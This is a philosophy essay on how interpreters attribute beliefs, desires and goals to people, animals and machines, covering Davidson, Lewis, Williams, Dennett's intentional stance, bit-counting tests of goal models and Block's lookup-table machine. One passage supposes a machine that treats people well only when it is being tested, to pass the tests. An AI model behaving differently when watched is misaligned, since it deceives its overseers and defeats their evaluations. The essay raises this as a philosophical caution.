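Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the general problem in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Davidson and Lewis both relied on a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory that recovers probabilities and utilities from a sufficiently rich set of preferences, but in most cases the preferences fix only the products of the two. In one of their examples, a woman named Karla considers two possibilities: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She may well think one more likely than the other, but we may not be able to tell which from her preferences.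 Other theorems do recover unique probabilities, but according to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, these either impose conditions that no actual person meets, so that ordinary people would turn out to have no beliefs, or start from information that the physical facts do not supply.

An interpreter applying charity can sometimes decide between the pessimist and the optimist by considering Karl's evidence. Their desires don't settle it, because the optimist's are sensible too, since an umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance otherwise. But if Karl has just read that rain is 80 per cent likely and has no reason to distrust the report, a person who reasons as we do would believe it. If he has no evidence about the weather, both interpretations remain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter applying charity this way must already know what evidence Karl has and how probable he thought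 rain was before he got it, which are facts about his mind.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, for example in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly. But he refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. This reply commits him to looking for more constraints, but it doesn't show that any exist. McCarthy later found that the constraints of Davidson and Lewis allow many incompatible interpretations of even a simple formal language, if they allow any.

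### Natural properties

Nine years later, Lewis produced a proof of this kind himself in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He considered an interpreter whose only rule is that Karl's beliefs and desires must rationalise whatever Karl would do in response to any evidence. Two possible worlds count as equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. The interpreter can exchange the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds without affecting any of Karl's choices. After enough exchanges, the interpreter may have Karl expecting the laws of nature to fail wherever he isn't looking, or wanting everything he never observes to be horrible.

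Lewis's remedy was to treat some contents as more eligible than others. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpreter should, other things being equal, ascribe beliefs and desires about the more natural ones. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. On this view, an emerald-hunter who could be thinking about either green or Goodman's "grue" is thinking about green. Likewise, someone who seems to want a long life does want that, rather than wanting to live long if he was not born on a Monday and to live an even number of weeks if he was.

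Lewis applied the same reasoning to Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. A pupil who has never worked with numbers that large has done nothing to show that she is adding rather than quadding, and she might just give up if faced with such a sum. Lewis thought that she is adding, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and would need something positive in its favour.

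The naturalness requirement rules out interpretations that use gerrymandered contents, but it doesn't resolve the umbrella case, because the pessimist and the optimist both think about rain and dry weather and differ only in the numbers. It also doesn't help determine whether a thing has a mind at all. Staying in place seems about as natural as a goal could be, so the requirement doesn't rule out attributing that goal to Dennett's lectern.

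In principle, the naturalness rule should apply to an octopus or a machine as well as to a human. Lewis denied that properties become natural because people take an interest in them, and that the rule rests on a psychological discovery about what people think. He also allowed for strange minds, since someone who decided to quadd, and said so, would really be quadding. But if nothing in a machine's states or dispositions favours the strange interpretation, we attribute the ordinary concept to it by default. The values that Lewis's charity supplies transfer less well, since a basic desire for a long life is a fair guess about an animal but a poor one about a chess program.

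### The bubble puzzle

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, worked out the exchange of equivalent worlds in detail and called the result the bubble puzzle. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, and the notes fly up where he can catch them. The ordinary explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a world like ours. Another explanation is that he believes the world behaves normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. Either combination of belief and desire would lead him to hit the seesaw.

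Williams proved that, on Jeffrey's decision theory, such an alternative is available for everything Karl would ever do. Sort the possible worlds into cells, with two worlds in one cell if no evidence that Karl could receive and no act that he could perform would distinguish them. The value of a cell c is the average value of the worlds w in it, weighted by their probabilities:

v(c) = Σ p(w | c) × v(w)

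If two interpretations agree on the probability and value of every cell, they also agree on the value of every act, whatever Karl learns. The interpreter can do anything inside a cell that preserves these totals. He could move all of Karl's confidence to worlds with only empty space beyond his surroundings, or leave everything inside the cells undefined, so that Karl has no opinion about whether there are stars or only the appearance of them. The two interpretations in the umbrella case disagreed about how likely rain was, which Karl's evidence might settle, but these agree about everything Karl could ever check.

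How the puzzle arises depends on the theory of choice. Lewis favoured causal decision theory, on which an agent weighs acts by what they would bring about rather than by what they would be evidence for. Williams shows that on this theory exchanging two worlds can change the value of an act, in one example from 7.8 to −45. But the puzzle returns if the interpreter exchanges entire causal backgrounds instead of single worlds.

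In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams therefore requires more than coherence. Chalmers sets out the main additions in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. Williams takes the contents of perception and action from a separate theory, based on the functions of the states involved. He then looks for the interpretation that makes the subject most rational in a substantive sense, which includes learning sensibly from experience, preferring good explanations and having reasonable moral views. An interpretation on which Karl believes that the world ends a few hundred miles away makes him coherent, but it fails because he has no good reason to believe this. According to Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, the same requirement excludes twisted concepts such as "grue", because such properties don't figure in genuine explanations and somebody who relied on them would be responding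 badly to the evidence.

Substantive rationality thus replaces naturalness and also removes the bubbles. But it settles the umbrella case only when Karl has evidence about the weather, and it provides no basis for choosing between interpretations that make him equally reasonable. Chalmers doubts that it is needed. He argues that if perception already represents distances, Karl can combine shorter distances he can see to form the thought of something 200 metres away, which is outside the bubble. Williams replies that a perceptual state with the function of registering a distance also has the function of registering any relation that matches distance inside the bubble and differs from it outside. Nothing in the history of Karl's perceptual system, even including all his ancestors, distinguishes the two.

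Chalmers also doubts that being reasonable is part of having a mind. We can easily imagine a completely amoral agent and, with slightly more effort, one who expects the future to be unlike the past. It is much harder to imagine an agent who cannot draw the simplest deductive conclusions or who systematically works against its own ends. Williams means his theory to cover octopuses, aliens and future general AI, and it allows for amoral agents, since behaviour can force an interpreter to recognise one. But when the behaviour leaves the question open, the interpreter must favour the more reasonable mind. A machine that treats people well whenever anyone is testing it might care about them or might only want to pass the tests. If both interpretations fit everything it is disposed to do, an interpreter who has to maximise moral reasonableness will prefer to say that it cares, which is a risky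 assumption to make about a machine.

### Whether charity can find no mind

An interpreter can use charity to choose among the minds a thing might have, but it is much less clear that she can use it to conclude that the thing has no mind. Lewis's theory allows that conclusion, at least officially. He said that Karl "might have no beliefs, desires, or meanings at all", and he treated it as an empirical claim that nearly every human being has a set of attitudes that fits the principles.

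Even a rock can satisfy Lewis's principle of rationalisation. If we suppose that the rock is indifferent to everything, all its options have the same expected utility, so staying put ties for the highest, which is all the principle demands. The rock also never contradicts itself or acts against its preferences, so it would score higher than Karl if rationality were the only measure.

Adding Lewis's version of charity would give the rock our basic values and our method of learning from evidence. The rock has no senses and so no evidence, which would leave it with whatever we would believe before having any experience. It can't move by itself, so it never has the opportunity to act on its values. We could therefore interpret it as a blind, deaf and paralysed person who wants to be somewhere else, but its behaviour is also consistent with being content to stay. The principles would then be trivial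 in scope, because they apply even to rocks, and, for rocks at least, trivial in content, because they don't settle what the rock wants.

A minimum standard of rationality does little to prevent trivial attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Davidson the view that something counts as a mind only if it meets certain rational standards. This might exclude a system that behaves chaotically, though chaos is hard to establish when an interpreter can fit a reward function to almost any behaviour. It does not exclude a system that does nothing. Williams's formula sets no minimum, because the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most rational. Among any finite number of interpretations, at least one is the best, however poor it is.

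Both theories do exclude the rock, but through assumptions they make before applying charity. By 1983 Lewis was starting from a subject whose inner states are caused by its surroundings and in turn cause its behaviour. Round objects in front of Karl typically produce a state in him that affects what he does next. The rock has no such state, unless the account of inner states is permissive enough for an interpreter to find one. Williams starts from perceptions and actions that have functions, and the rock has neither. He also makes the range of permissible interpretations depend on how the subject works inside. A machine could have Sally's experiences and behave just as she does while finding each response in an enormous lookup table. Williams says that it would be "as dumb as a toaster" and denies that it shares her beliefs.

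In a 1983 postscript to his earlier paper, Lewis adds that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl alone rather than about Karl as a member of a kind. The roles that Karl's states typically play in others like him may then also matter. For a newly built machine, it would be hard to say which other machines belong to its kind.

### Language and a shared world

Davidson's reasons for denying that rocks and most machines have minds come from requirements he added to charity. He held that a thinker must have a rich network of attitudes, a language, and causal contact with a world it shares with others.

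Requiring a rich network of attitudes does not prevent trivial attribution if the interpreter can invent the network, as the case of the paralysed rock shows. The attitudes must also affect what the subject does, and Davidson thought that only language makes behaviour varied enough to tell them apart. A dog barking up an oak after a cat might believe that the cat is in the oak, or that it is in the tallest tree in the garden, which is the same tree. We could ask a person which they believed, but nothing the dog does seems to favour one belief over the other.

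Davidson also argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that this concept requires language. In his example, a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, looks, and finds none. As Notes from the Wired retells the argument, the man is surprised, and his surprise involves being aware of the contrast between what he believed and what was true. Davidson concluded that "in order to think, one must have the concept of a thought."

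Davidson's demand for a shared world came from his account of how words and thoughts get their objects. When a child says "rain", many things have caused the response, from the clouds to the nerve endings in the child's ears. Davidson held in *The Second Person* (1992), cited in Roskies's account of his master argument, that a thinker has to interact with somebody else to "triangulate" and so fix what the thoughts are about. The relevant cause is the one to which both of them are responding. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson accepted the consequence that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact replica of him, the replica would talk and behave just as he did but mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them from anything. Williams similarly denies that a duplicate of Sally formed by pure chance would have experiences with content, but his reason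 is that nothing in it would have a function.

Davidson applied these demands to machines in *Turing's Test* (1990). Alan Turing had proposed counting a computer as thinking if an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, could not tell which was which. Davidson replied that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers. The interrogator sees well-formed sentences, but to know what they mean, an interpreter has to observe what in the shared world causes the speaker to produce them. The machine must also have a history of dealing with other speakers and with the things it talks about. Charity by itself would lead an interpreter to attribute thought to the machine, since the typed answers are in English, mostly consistent and mostly true. Davidson objects to relying on typed answers alone, but leaves open that a machine with the right history could think.

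Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls Davidson's reasoning fallacious. He grants that some concepts include a causal connection to their object, but denies that thinking as such therefore requires one. His point would hold if a system could do arithmetic, or reason about what follows from what, without ever having contact with a physical thing. Davidson can answer that such a system would still need somebody to interpret its symbols as numbers. Whether or not this answer succeeds, Davidson's demand for a causal connection is more persuasive for sentences about rain than for sentences about prime numbers.

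These demands exclude the rock, the lectern and the thermostat, none of which speaks. They also exclude dogs, apes and human infants, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject them. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers several things Davidson might have meant by having the concept of belief, and argues that evidence from developmental and comparative psychology shows his argument to be unsound on each of them. Its premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. A commentary, *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, suggests a possible error in the argument. One may need the concept of belief to recognise one's own state as a belief, but it does not follow that one needs it to believe something about a cat. The example of surprise has the same weakness. A dog that searches for a ball its owner only pretended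 to throw seems to have expected a ball, and it can change its mind about where the ball is without thinking about its own mind.

Hans-Johann Glock finds Davidson's argument from the concept of belief unconvincing and holds that animals can have simple thoughts, but he thinks Davidson's other arguments, including the one from holism, help show how far thought depends on language. Williams goes further and allows that a creature without language can have quite complex thoughts. He imagines a creature that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each sheep, and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If the number it aims for changes as the flock changes, the behaviour isn't a fixed reflex, and he sees no reason to deny that the creature believes there are eleven sheep in the pen.

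The sheep-counter suggests a weaker role for language than Davidson gave it. Speech is extremely good evidence of fine distinctions in what somebody thinks, but a creature's other behaviour can be evidence of coarser ones. Lewis's procedure allows for this because the interpreter settles attitudes before considering language. The interpreter can say that the dog believes the cat is up there, and leave open whether the dog thinks of the tree as the oak or as the tallest tree in the garden.

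## Dennett's intentional stance and the test of predictive gain

Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs much more freely than Davidson did. He thinks we can predict dogs, fish and even clams by asking what they believe and want, and that any system we can reliably predict in this way is a believer. An interpreter can always invent beliefs and desires that fit past behavior, even for a star, but it should be harder to invent ones that help predict what happens next.

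### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett explained the idea in 1971 by imagining someone playing against a chess computer who wants to know its next move. The player could take the physical stance by examining the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the input energy through the circuits to the resulting move. This would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for anyone to track. People mostly take the physical stance towards computers that have stopped working, for example when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

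From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and follows the program, assuming that every part does its job. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as whole routines for generating strategies. This method is quicker than working from the physics, but it fails when something breaks. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they can't do so if the clock has been filled with liquid helium.

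The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The player works out which move would be best, given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. This is riskier still, since the program may play badly. But it greatly narrows the range of moves to consider, because perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

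Dennett concluded that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who wants to know what it will do. The same person might take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. In 1971 he thought it beside the point to ask whether the computer really had beliefs. By 1981 he was defending the stronger claim that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance. The objection about rocks and lecterns is much more serious for this claim, which is about what believers are and not just about when it is convenient to talk about beliefs.

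### Choosing the beliefs and desires

Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires a system ought to have in its situation, so an interpreter can't choose them simply because they fit its behavior. The beliefs it ought to have are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she normally has no interest in it and so no belief about it. An interpreter who wants to attribute a false belief to her has to explain how she came by it, usually from true ones. For example, she might believe something false because she knows that Jones told her it and that he is usually reliable.

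To attribute desires, the interpreter starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes is the best means to these. Strange or harmful desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do. Finally, the interpreter works out what a rational agent with these beliefs and desires would do. For example, a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another should believe that the cat is at the first and the cheese at the second. It should also want to eat and stay alive, so we expect it to go for the cheese.

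Dennett justified the word "ought" by appeal to natural selection. If we found unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, we could work out from their surroundings and constitution what they need to survive and reproduce, and expect selection to have equipped them to pursue it. A star has no needs, so these rules give no reason to say that it wished to collide. Artefacts are more difficult, because a chess program gets its goal from the people who built it, but the lectern also serves its builders' purpose, which it does best by standing still.

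### The lectern and the engineer

Dennett rejected the idea that a lectern wants to stay where it is. He objected that we had chosen its belief and desire to fit, "in a quite unprincipled way", and that we learned nothing new by attributing them. An interpreter who appeals to the lectern's purpose can answer the first objection but not the second. By contrast, Dennett said, the intentional stance often lets us make predictions about people, animals and computers that we could get by no other practical method.

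Whether the intentional stance improves prediction depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can predict a thermostat without asking what it wants may still be unable to keep track of a space probe without thinking of it as trying to do some things and avoid others. A sufficiently powerful physicist could predict the probe without thinking of it that way. If an attribution is correct only for people who gain from it, a thermostat has beliefs when a householder predicts it but not when an engineer does. Dennett called this sort of result intolerable. He answered that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

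This does not solve the problem of the lectern, because the stance perfectly predicts that the lectern will stay put. The stance offers no gain over other methods of prediction, but we can treat gain as an objective fact only if we specify those methods without referring to what anyone happens to know.

Dennett did not claim a sharp boundary between things that have beliefs and goals and things that don't. He described apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come, and cited an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. He said the strategy works in these cases "at least a little bit". A defender of his view therefore doesn't have to deny beliefs and goals to everything simple, but does have to explain why the lectern has none at all.

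### A thermostat with more to do

Dennett used the thermostat to explain why some systems have beliefs about definite things. An ordinary thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of a room or a boiler, and the same mechanism could control a water tank. It is therefore more accurate to say that it believes the A is too F and that it should do K, where the letters stand for whatever somebody has connected it to.

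As we give a thermostat more connections to the world, fewer interpretations of its states fit. Suppose it gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that the room is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each of its inner states now has more causes and effects, and an engineer could no longer install it in a train to control the speed. If somebody moved it to a different environment, it would detect the change and go into a different state. Dennett thought a single interpretation eventually becomes unavoidable in practice, though never in principle. He credited McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

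The richer thermostat's added connections also rule out the deviant interpretation that it wants the room cold and believes that boilers cool rooms. It repeatedly senses the room getting warmer when the boiler is on, so by Dennett's rules it should believe that boilers warm rooms. Added connections do not help to tell apart the pessimist and the optimist who both carry umbrellas, because those two would make the same choices whatever they learned.

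Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a more exact method for choosing between contents. Suppose a monkey calls when there is a leopard nearby and the other monkeys climb trees. It might want them to believe that there is a leopard, or it might only want them in the trees. To support the first interpretation, we need cases in which the call would lead the others to respond suitably to a leopard in some way other than climbing a tree. If the calls occur in all these cases, the leopard is what they have in common. The interpreter therefore can't choose the more complex interpretation without showing that the simpler one leaves out some of the behaviour.

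Schweizer objects that the metal strip in a thermostat is not literally about anything, and that we project content onto it because this is useful. This seems right for the ordinary thermostat, since the device would be the same if we said that the strip represented a tank. The objection is less convincing for the device that buys its own fuel, because we couldn't explain most of its purchases if we called its states beliefs about tanks.

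### Counting the bits

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a way to compare descriptions without mentioning anyone's ignorance. His example was a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. A computer printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then added some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one to record whether each dot is black or white. Giving the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits if there are few exceptions. Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. He proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

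Dennett required the system to be able to describe any picture of this size, which rules out saving bits just by giving one picture a short name. If "F" stands for a particular picture, sending "F" takes hardly any bits. But there are 2^900 possible pictures, so if each has a name, the name takes 900 bits in the worst case, the same as the full list.

The same method works for goals. Suppose a delivery robot has turned left or right at 10,000 junctions. A full record of its turns takes 10,000 bits. Anyone who knows the floor plan and the delivery requests could instead use a goal model, which says that the robot is trying to reach the right address by the shortest open route. Suppose it takes 500 bits to state the model, including how the robot chooses between routes, and that it gives the wrong turn 5 per cent of the time. To recover the exact record we must also say where the errors are.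 If the errors are scattered at random, an efficient code for them costs, for each turn,

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, where e is the error rate. For e = 0.05 this is about 0.2864, so correcting the errors costs about 2,864 bits. The total is 3,364 bits, about a third of the original record.

A system can fail this test. If the robot turned at random, a 500-bit model of its goals would be wrong half the time. Correcting the errors would take 10,000 bits, so using the model would make the message longer. For a record this long, a 500-bit model shortens the message only if it is wrong less than about 37 per cent of the time.

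The test also limits how far an interpreter can excuse wrong predictions. Dennett imagines someone defending an interpretation of a woman by saying that she did not believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. When a model is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, removing one more error saves only about four bits. Stating this excuse takes far more, so an interpreter who wants a short description should accept the error unless the same excuse explains many others. An interpreter could defend almost any attribution with enough excuses, but the description would soon be longer than the record.

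### Which rival descriptions count

Suppose we also record 10,000 times whether the lectern has moved. It never has, and we can say so in perhaps 20 bits. We could instead use 500 bits to describe its beliefs about the civilised world and its desire to remain at the centre. The table compares these descriptions and includes a case in which we can write out the robot's entire program in 3,000 bits.

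| Record | Description | Bits to state it | Bits to correct errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's turns | Full list | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Robot's turns | Goal model | 500 | 2,864 | 3,364 |
| Robot's turns | Program | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Lectern | Full list | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Lectern | "It never moves" | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lectern | Goal model | 500 | 0 | 500 |

If a description only has to be shorter than the full list, the lectern's goal model passes easily and does better than the robot's. Dennett could reply that the real pattern is just that the lectern stays still, and that the belief and desire add nothing. This reply is surely correct, but it depends on comparing the goal model with the 20-bit physical description.

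If a system has a goal only when the goal model is shorter than every alternative, the lectern doesn't qualify, but neither does the robot once we count its program as an alternative. The result also depends on how long we watch. After 5,000 turns the goal model would take about 1,932 bits and the program still 3,000, so the goal model would be shorter. The program becomes shorter at about 8,700 turns, because the bits needed to correct the goal model's errors increase with the record, while those needed to state the program do not. It would be absurd to say that the robot loses its goal at that point.

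Dennett did not want the most accurate description to rule out the others. He imagined two bettors, Jones, who relies on a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who relies on a complicated pattern with few. Brown may say that Jones has mistaken order for noise, but Jones can reply that he is getting rich too, and with less work. Dennett counted both patterns as real. On this view, the robot keeps its goal even after we have read its program. But we are again comparing each description with the full list, so we still need a reason to exclude the lectern.

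A better reason concerns the work of calculating a prediction, which the number of bits does not measure. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. Such cells can form a general-purpose computer, so a pattern of about ten trillion cells could play chess against itself. The rule alone is enough to predict every move, but only if somebody calculates trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who knows that the pattern plays chess can instead look at the position and work out the best move in her head. Describing the lectern as an agent saves no such work, because "it never moves" is already as easy to use as a description can be.

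To predict the chess moves from the cells, we also need to know which groups of cells stand for which moves. An interpreter free to choose any scheme could build the game into the scheme, for example by pairing the successive states of a rock with the moves of a famous match. Millhouse (2021) proposes to judge a pattern by how short a program could compute the interpretation from the physical system. A program that listed a move for each state of the rock would need to be about as long as the match, so the rock would be a very poor candidate for a chess player. Martínez also builds on Dennett's idea, using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another. Researchers have since developed formal measures of agency that make the rival descriptions explicit.

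A more worrying limitation of compression is that it may not settle which goal a system has. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown again, now interpreting a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most things and are about equally accurate overall, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Jones may count this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett concluded that there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Measured in bits, the error about the suicide is no larger than the error about the lobster. Two goal models of a machine could therefore compress its record equally well but predict differently on the one decision that matters most to the people around it.

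### An observer with no need of the stance

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected with a case in which attributing beliefs does not make prediction easier. Suppose Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the particles alone. They would have no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer has to attribute them to a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on whether attributing them helps someone predict behavior, we apparently have none as far as the Martians are concerned.

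Dennett replied that the Martians could predict each case correctly and still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movement of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another person could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Anyone who doesn't know this has missed the pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human immediately predicts that a car will arrive and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, and is astonished that the human got the right answer from so little information.

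A critic may answer that the Martians could calculate what would happen if the broker moved his fingers differently, and find that it makes no difference. Dennett would presumably say that they had then found the pattern and were only refusing to call it an order. He also thought the Martians could not avoid the intentional stance altogether, because any being that makes predictions and exchanges them with others has to treat itself and the others as believers.

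Attributing goals to a system takes more than finding the intentional stance natural. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assemble into snakes, which swim about, pick up stray spheres and go faster as they grow. People who watch the videos find it hard not to see hungry predators, although physicists can explain the movements completely using mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid dynamics. beim Graben takes this as evidence that even an observer who knows the physics can use the intentional stance. That is true, but we would also need to know whether the supposed hunger helps predict anything, for instance that a snake will find a way round a barrier to reach more spheres. If it doesn't, attributing hunger to the snake is as trivial as attributing beliefs and desires to the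 lectern.

The case of the stockbroker suggests an added constraint, that physically different processes must lead to the same result, with no simple mechanism to explain why. Bennett calls a very similar constraint the unity condition. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, and does nothing else to get food, we have no reason to say that it wants food. Bennett thinks that Dennett often relies on the condition and should make it an explicit requirement, which would exclude thermostats. But discoveries about how a system works could then overturn an attribution. If somebody found that one simple reflex explained all of an animal's apparent food-seeking, we would have to stop saying that it wants food, even though our predictions had been excellent.

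### Irrational people and robots

The intentional stance starts by assuming that people are rational, but they often aren't. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and have to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over the E and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave the 7 alone, and many turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule. Someone who assumed perfect rationality would keep making the wrong prediction for most people, however many she tested.

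In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published thirty years earlier, Stich (2011) criticizes Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". He suggests a "derationalized" version of an intentional system, which he thinks would better describe our ordinary notions of belief and desire and would also suit cognitive science. We could then say that people want to test Wason's rule and understand it, but reason badly about the 7 card.

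Dennett had allowed for some irrationality. The interpreter starts from the ideal of rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He thought that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. This is plausible for self-deception but not for the cards, where the person's aim and beliefs can be clear even though she makes a mistake.

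Stich's criticism suggests that the attributed beliefs and desires should lead to behaviour through the system's actual ways of reasoning, including its regular mistakes. This improves predictions but weakens the protection against trivial attribution. Under Dennett's original rule, an interpreter who says that a lectern wants to be in Paris has to explain why it never sets off. If she may also invent faults in its reasoning, she can say that it always draws the wrong conclusion about how to get there. To prevent this, we have to count the bits needed to describe the faults or find independent evidence of them. Wason's experiment provides such evidence because many people make the same mistake.

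Dennett also left it unclear what rationality requires. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) quotes Dennett's remark "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". Datteri points out that even if Dennett had adopted standard decision theory, we could not make precise predictions without knowing which actions the system considers and how it evaluates the results. The delivery robot's 500-bit model had to include a rule for choosing between routes because we cannot predict which way the robot will turn just from knowing that it wants to deliver parcels.

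Datteri mainly criticises research on whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. Experimenters typically show people pictures of a robot and ask them to choose between a mental and a mechanical description. He argues that this tests only whether people attribute mental states to the robot. A pedestrian may think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still not expect it to stop, because she thinks machines can act irrationally. People may also regard a system as rational without attributing any mental states to it. Datteri's example is the approach of the psychologist John Anderson, who predicts a system's behaviour by identifying its goal, its environment and its computational limits, and then working out the best response. On this approach, a thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature within a range but no desire to do so.

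These experiments record what people are willing to say about robots, so they cannot show that robots pass Dennett's test, which concerns what people can predict. Researchers would come much closer to applying the test if they asked people what the robot would do next and compared the answers with those of people who had only a mechanical description.

### Answers from a tape

Some imaginary machines pass every test of behaviour but seem to have no mind. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes the best-known one, an earlier version of the lookup-table machine that Williams compared to a toaster. Programmers record every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints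 the next line. When the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its answers are always sensible, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. The machine has this capacity. A two-way radio does not, because it produces sensible replies only when a person at the other end hears the questions. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, and we think he is a genius until we learn how he does it. Block also argues that the case is not limited to typed conversation. If a creature's eyes work like a camera that produces pictures made of a limited number of dots, it could see only finitely many things in a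 given time. Programmers could then in principle store a response to each and build a robot that behaves in every situation as a person would.

Dennett's intentional stance works very well on Block's machine, because anyone who knows Aunt Bertha can predict roughly what it will say about her nephew by asking what she believes and wants. According to a rough estimate that Block discusses, the machine might need 10^1500 recorded conversations. A description of Aunt Bertha's attitudes is incomparably shorter than those recordings, so the predictive gain is far greater than for a machine with an efficient program. This is a further problem for Dennett's view, because if a large gain is the sign of a mind, Block's machine gives stronger evidence of one than the efficient machine does, even though its mechanism is much cruder.

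One objection is that nobody could build the tape machine, since the universe has far fewer than 10^1500 particles. Block answers that a definition has to be correct for possible cases as well as actual ones. His opponents might revise the definition to require that an intelligent system give sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially. But this is a condition on how the system works inside, and Block was arguing that intelligence depends on such conditions. The condition is also hard to state, because some version of the tape machine might pass if the system only has to postpone exponential growth until the conversation ends, while human beings might fail if it has to avoid that growth altogether.

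The size of the tape does help Dennett if we treat the intentional stance as a source of evidence. He argued in the same year that small increases in what a system can do tend to require enormous increases in its complexity. Since the brain is finite, compact and fast, it must represent things economically. Any real system that can hold an hour's conversation on any subject almost certainly does so too, which makes its behaviour good evidence about its inner organisation. But Dennett had made the stronger claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer.

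An interpretationist can also accept that the tape machine has beliefs. The machine does everything we would take as evidence of belief in anyone else, and we may deny that it believes anything only because we picture a reel of tape. This position is consistent, but it gives up a distinction most people think important, between working out an answer and playing back one that somebody else worked out. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to both Dennett and Davidson the idea that the truth about someone's beliefs must match what an ideal interpreter would judge. If the ideal interpreter may look inside the machine, she can find the tape and refuse to attribute beliefs, but then her judgement no longer rests on behaviour alone.

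In 1983, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case in which a computer on Mars controls a human-looking body by radio. The computer stores what a typical human would do after every possible history of experience, so the body behaves exactly as a person would in all circumstances. We could predict its behavior well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but the body seems to be a puppet, and the computer only looks up its responses.

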